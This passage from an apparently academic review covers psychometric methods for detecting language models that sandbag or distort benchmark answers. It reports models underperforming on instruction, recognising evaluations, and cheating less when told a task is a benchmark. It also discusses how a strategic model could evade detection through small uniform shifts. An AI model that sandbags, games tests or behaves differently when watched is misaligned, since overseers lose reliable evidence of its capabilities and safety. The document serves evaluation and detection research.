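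Some of the disagreement between the two checks comes only from where the thresholds were set. When told to find the right answer and avoid it, Llama-3-8B chose option I almost every time, but the second check still classified its answers as related to content because a correlation of .07 is just outside the limit. The other disagreements suggest that the checks measure partly different things. When told to underperform, Llama favoured one letter but still did better on easier questions.

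Cacioli's entropy rule flags 7 of the 12 combinations of instruction and language model, but the missed cases matter more for detection. The rule misses the vague instruction, which lowered both versions' scores by more than 8 points but left the answer letters fairly evenly spread. It would also flag some honest respondents. BgGPT probably answered "Yes" to all 250 questions in a reasoning benchmark, which would give it an entropy of zero even though it was not instructed to fail. Cacioli notes that the false-positive rate is unknown and that the check may work less well on more capable language models.

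In a December 2025 auditing exercise, Taylor, Black and colleagues found that black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did not reliably identify the sandbagging models (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

### Latent classes of language models

No published study appears to have fitted a mixture model with honest and distorting classes to language models. One obstacle is the number of respondents needed. Sen and Cohen recommend at least 2,000 people even for the simplest mixture model. Rivera and colleagues had 192 language models, 36 of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the earlier example, 1,000 related language models were equivalent to only about 95 unrelated ones. At that rate, matching 2,000 unrelated respondents would take about 21,000 language models.

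A calculation for the 196 HarmBench items suggests a similar conclusion. A second class in a two-parameter mixture adds 392 item parameters, more than twice the number of comparison models. For BIC to favor the second class, the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 1,000. If 17 of the 171 language models distorted their answers, each would have to contribute about 59 to that rise on average. The language model in the earlier example, which became cautious on 30 items, would contribute only about 29.

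An evaluator could lower the rise that BIC requires by specifying the distortion in advance. If the second class differs only by extra caution in one named category, it adds two parameters, the class size and the amount of extra caution. The required rise is then only about 5. This works only if the language models all distort their answers in the same category and the evaluator has guessed that category correctly.

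Another option is to treat many runs of one language model, under varied conditions, as the respondents. The classes would then separate runs in which the model answered by different rules. Thousands of runs are feasible, but they provide no information about other language models, and many would be nearly identical if there were little randomness in the answers.

The review *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) points out that a fitted mixture does not establish which process produced its classes, so finding two classes would still not show that one of them distorts its answers. Researchers who study language models have an advantage because they can prompt some runs to distort and check whether those runs fall into the suspected class.

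### Whether language models recognise tests

A language model can distort its answers strategically only if it recognises, at least to some degree, that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. The AUC ranged from .76 to .89, and each company's newest closed model outperformed its older ones. Because the researchers asked directly, the models may have recognised more evaluations than they would unprompted. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese language models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American ones within months.

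Some language models recognise tests without being asked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 identified which benchmark it was taking. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 language models treated the task as an evaluation in less than 5 percent of their written reasoning under every condition. Written reasoning can understate how often models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary ones.

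It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable. But Knecht and colleagues, whom Kaplan cites, found that such remarks had little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported only modest behavioural effects so far in Claude Sonnet 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives later, more worrying figures. It reports that Anthropic judged awareness of being tested to have shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about the direction or size of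 the effect.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task, but in only 7 percent when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was small, covering a single task, and its author calls the work tentative. Still, this kind of distortion, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested, would make a safety benchmark misleading.

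### Respondents that can choose their pattern

The best argument for using these methods on strategic language models is that they limit how much a model can gain without being noticed. Selective distortion lowers lz, and a large uniform shift is noticeable when compared with an earlier trait estimate, which leaves only small uniform shifts. Assuming a discrimination of 1, raising the trait level by 0.3 increases the chance of refusing a request from 50 to 57 percent, while the median uniform shift in the HarmBench experiment would increase it to 84 percent.

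Distorting evenly may also be difficult. A language model that recognises only some items as test questions will distort only those, producing the uneven pattern that lz detects. To pass for a weaker model, it would have to fail the items that weaker models fail, and Cacioli's small language models were bad at this. When told to imitate a less capable model, one version of Llama gave the same letter for 53 percent of its answers, and the other did so for 72 percent.

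The items in a benchmark often resemble one another, so a language model that recognises one as a test question may well recognise them all. The failures of small language models are also weak evidence of what larger ones can do. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that prompted distortion may be easier to catch than scheming, and that their experiments do not show whether the methods would detect a language model trained to evade them. Developers and evaluators who rely on lz should therefore give more weight to a low value than to a normal one, because a capable strategic system might also produce a normal value.

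The limit on undetected gains also depends on an undistorted baseline. The baseline usually comes from an earlier test, and if a language model was already distorting its answers on that test, its trait level will not appear to change. Kaplan concludes that a language model can defeat any behavioural measurement if it behaves differently on test-like questions. In his data, drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, but he could not rule the problem out.

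A baseline from ordinary use would be harder to distort, since the requests would look less like a test. But users rarely send the requests found in a benchmark, and the benchmark's item parameters do not apply to other requests. An evaluator would have to hide benchmark items among real requests, or estimate new parameters from requests that several language models have already received in ordinary use.
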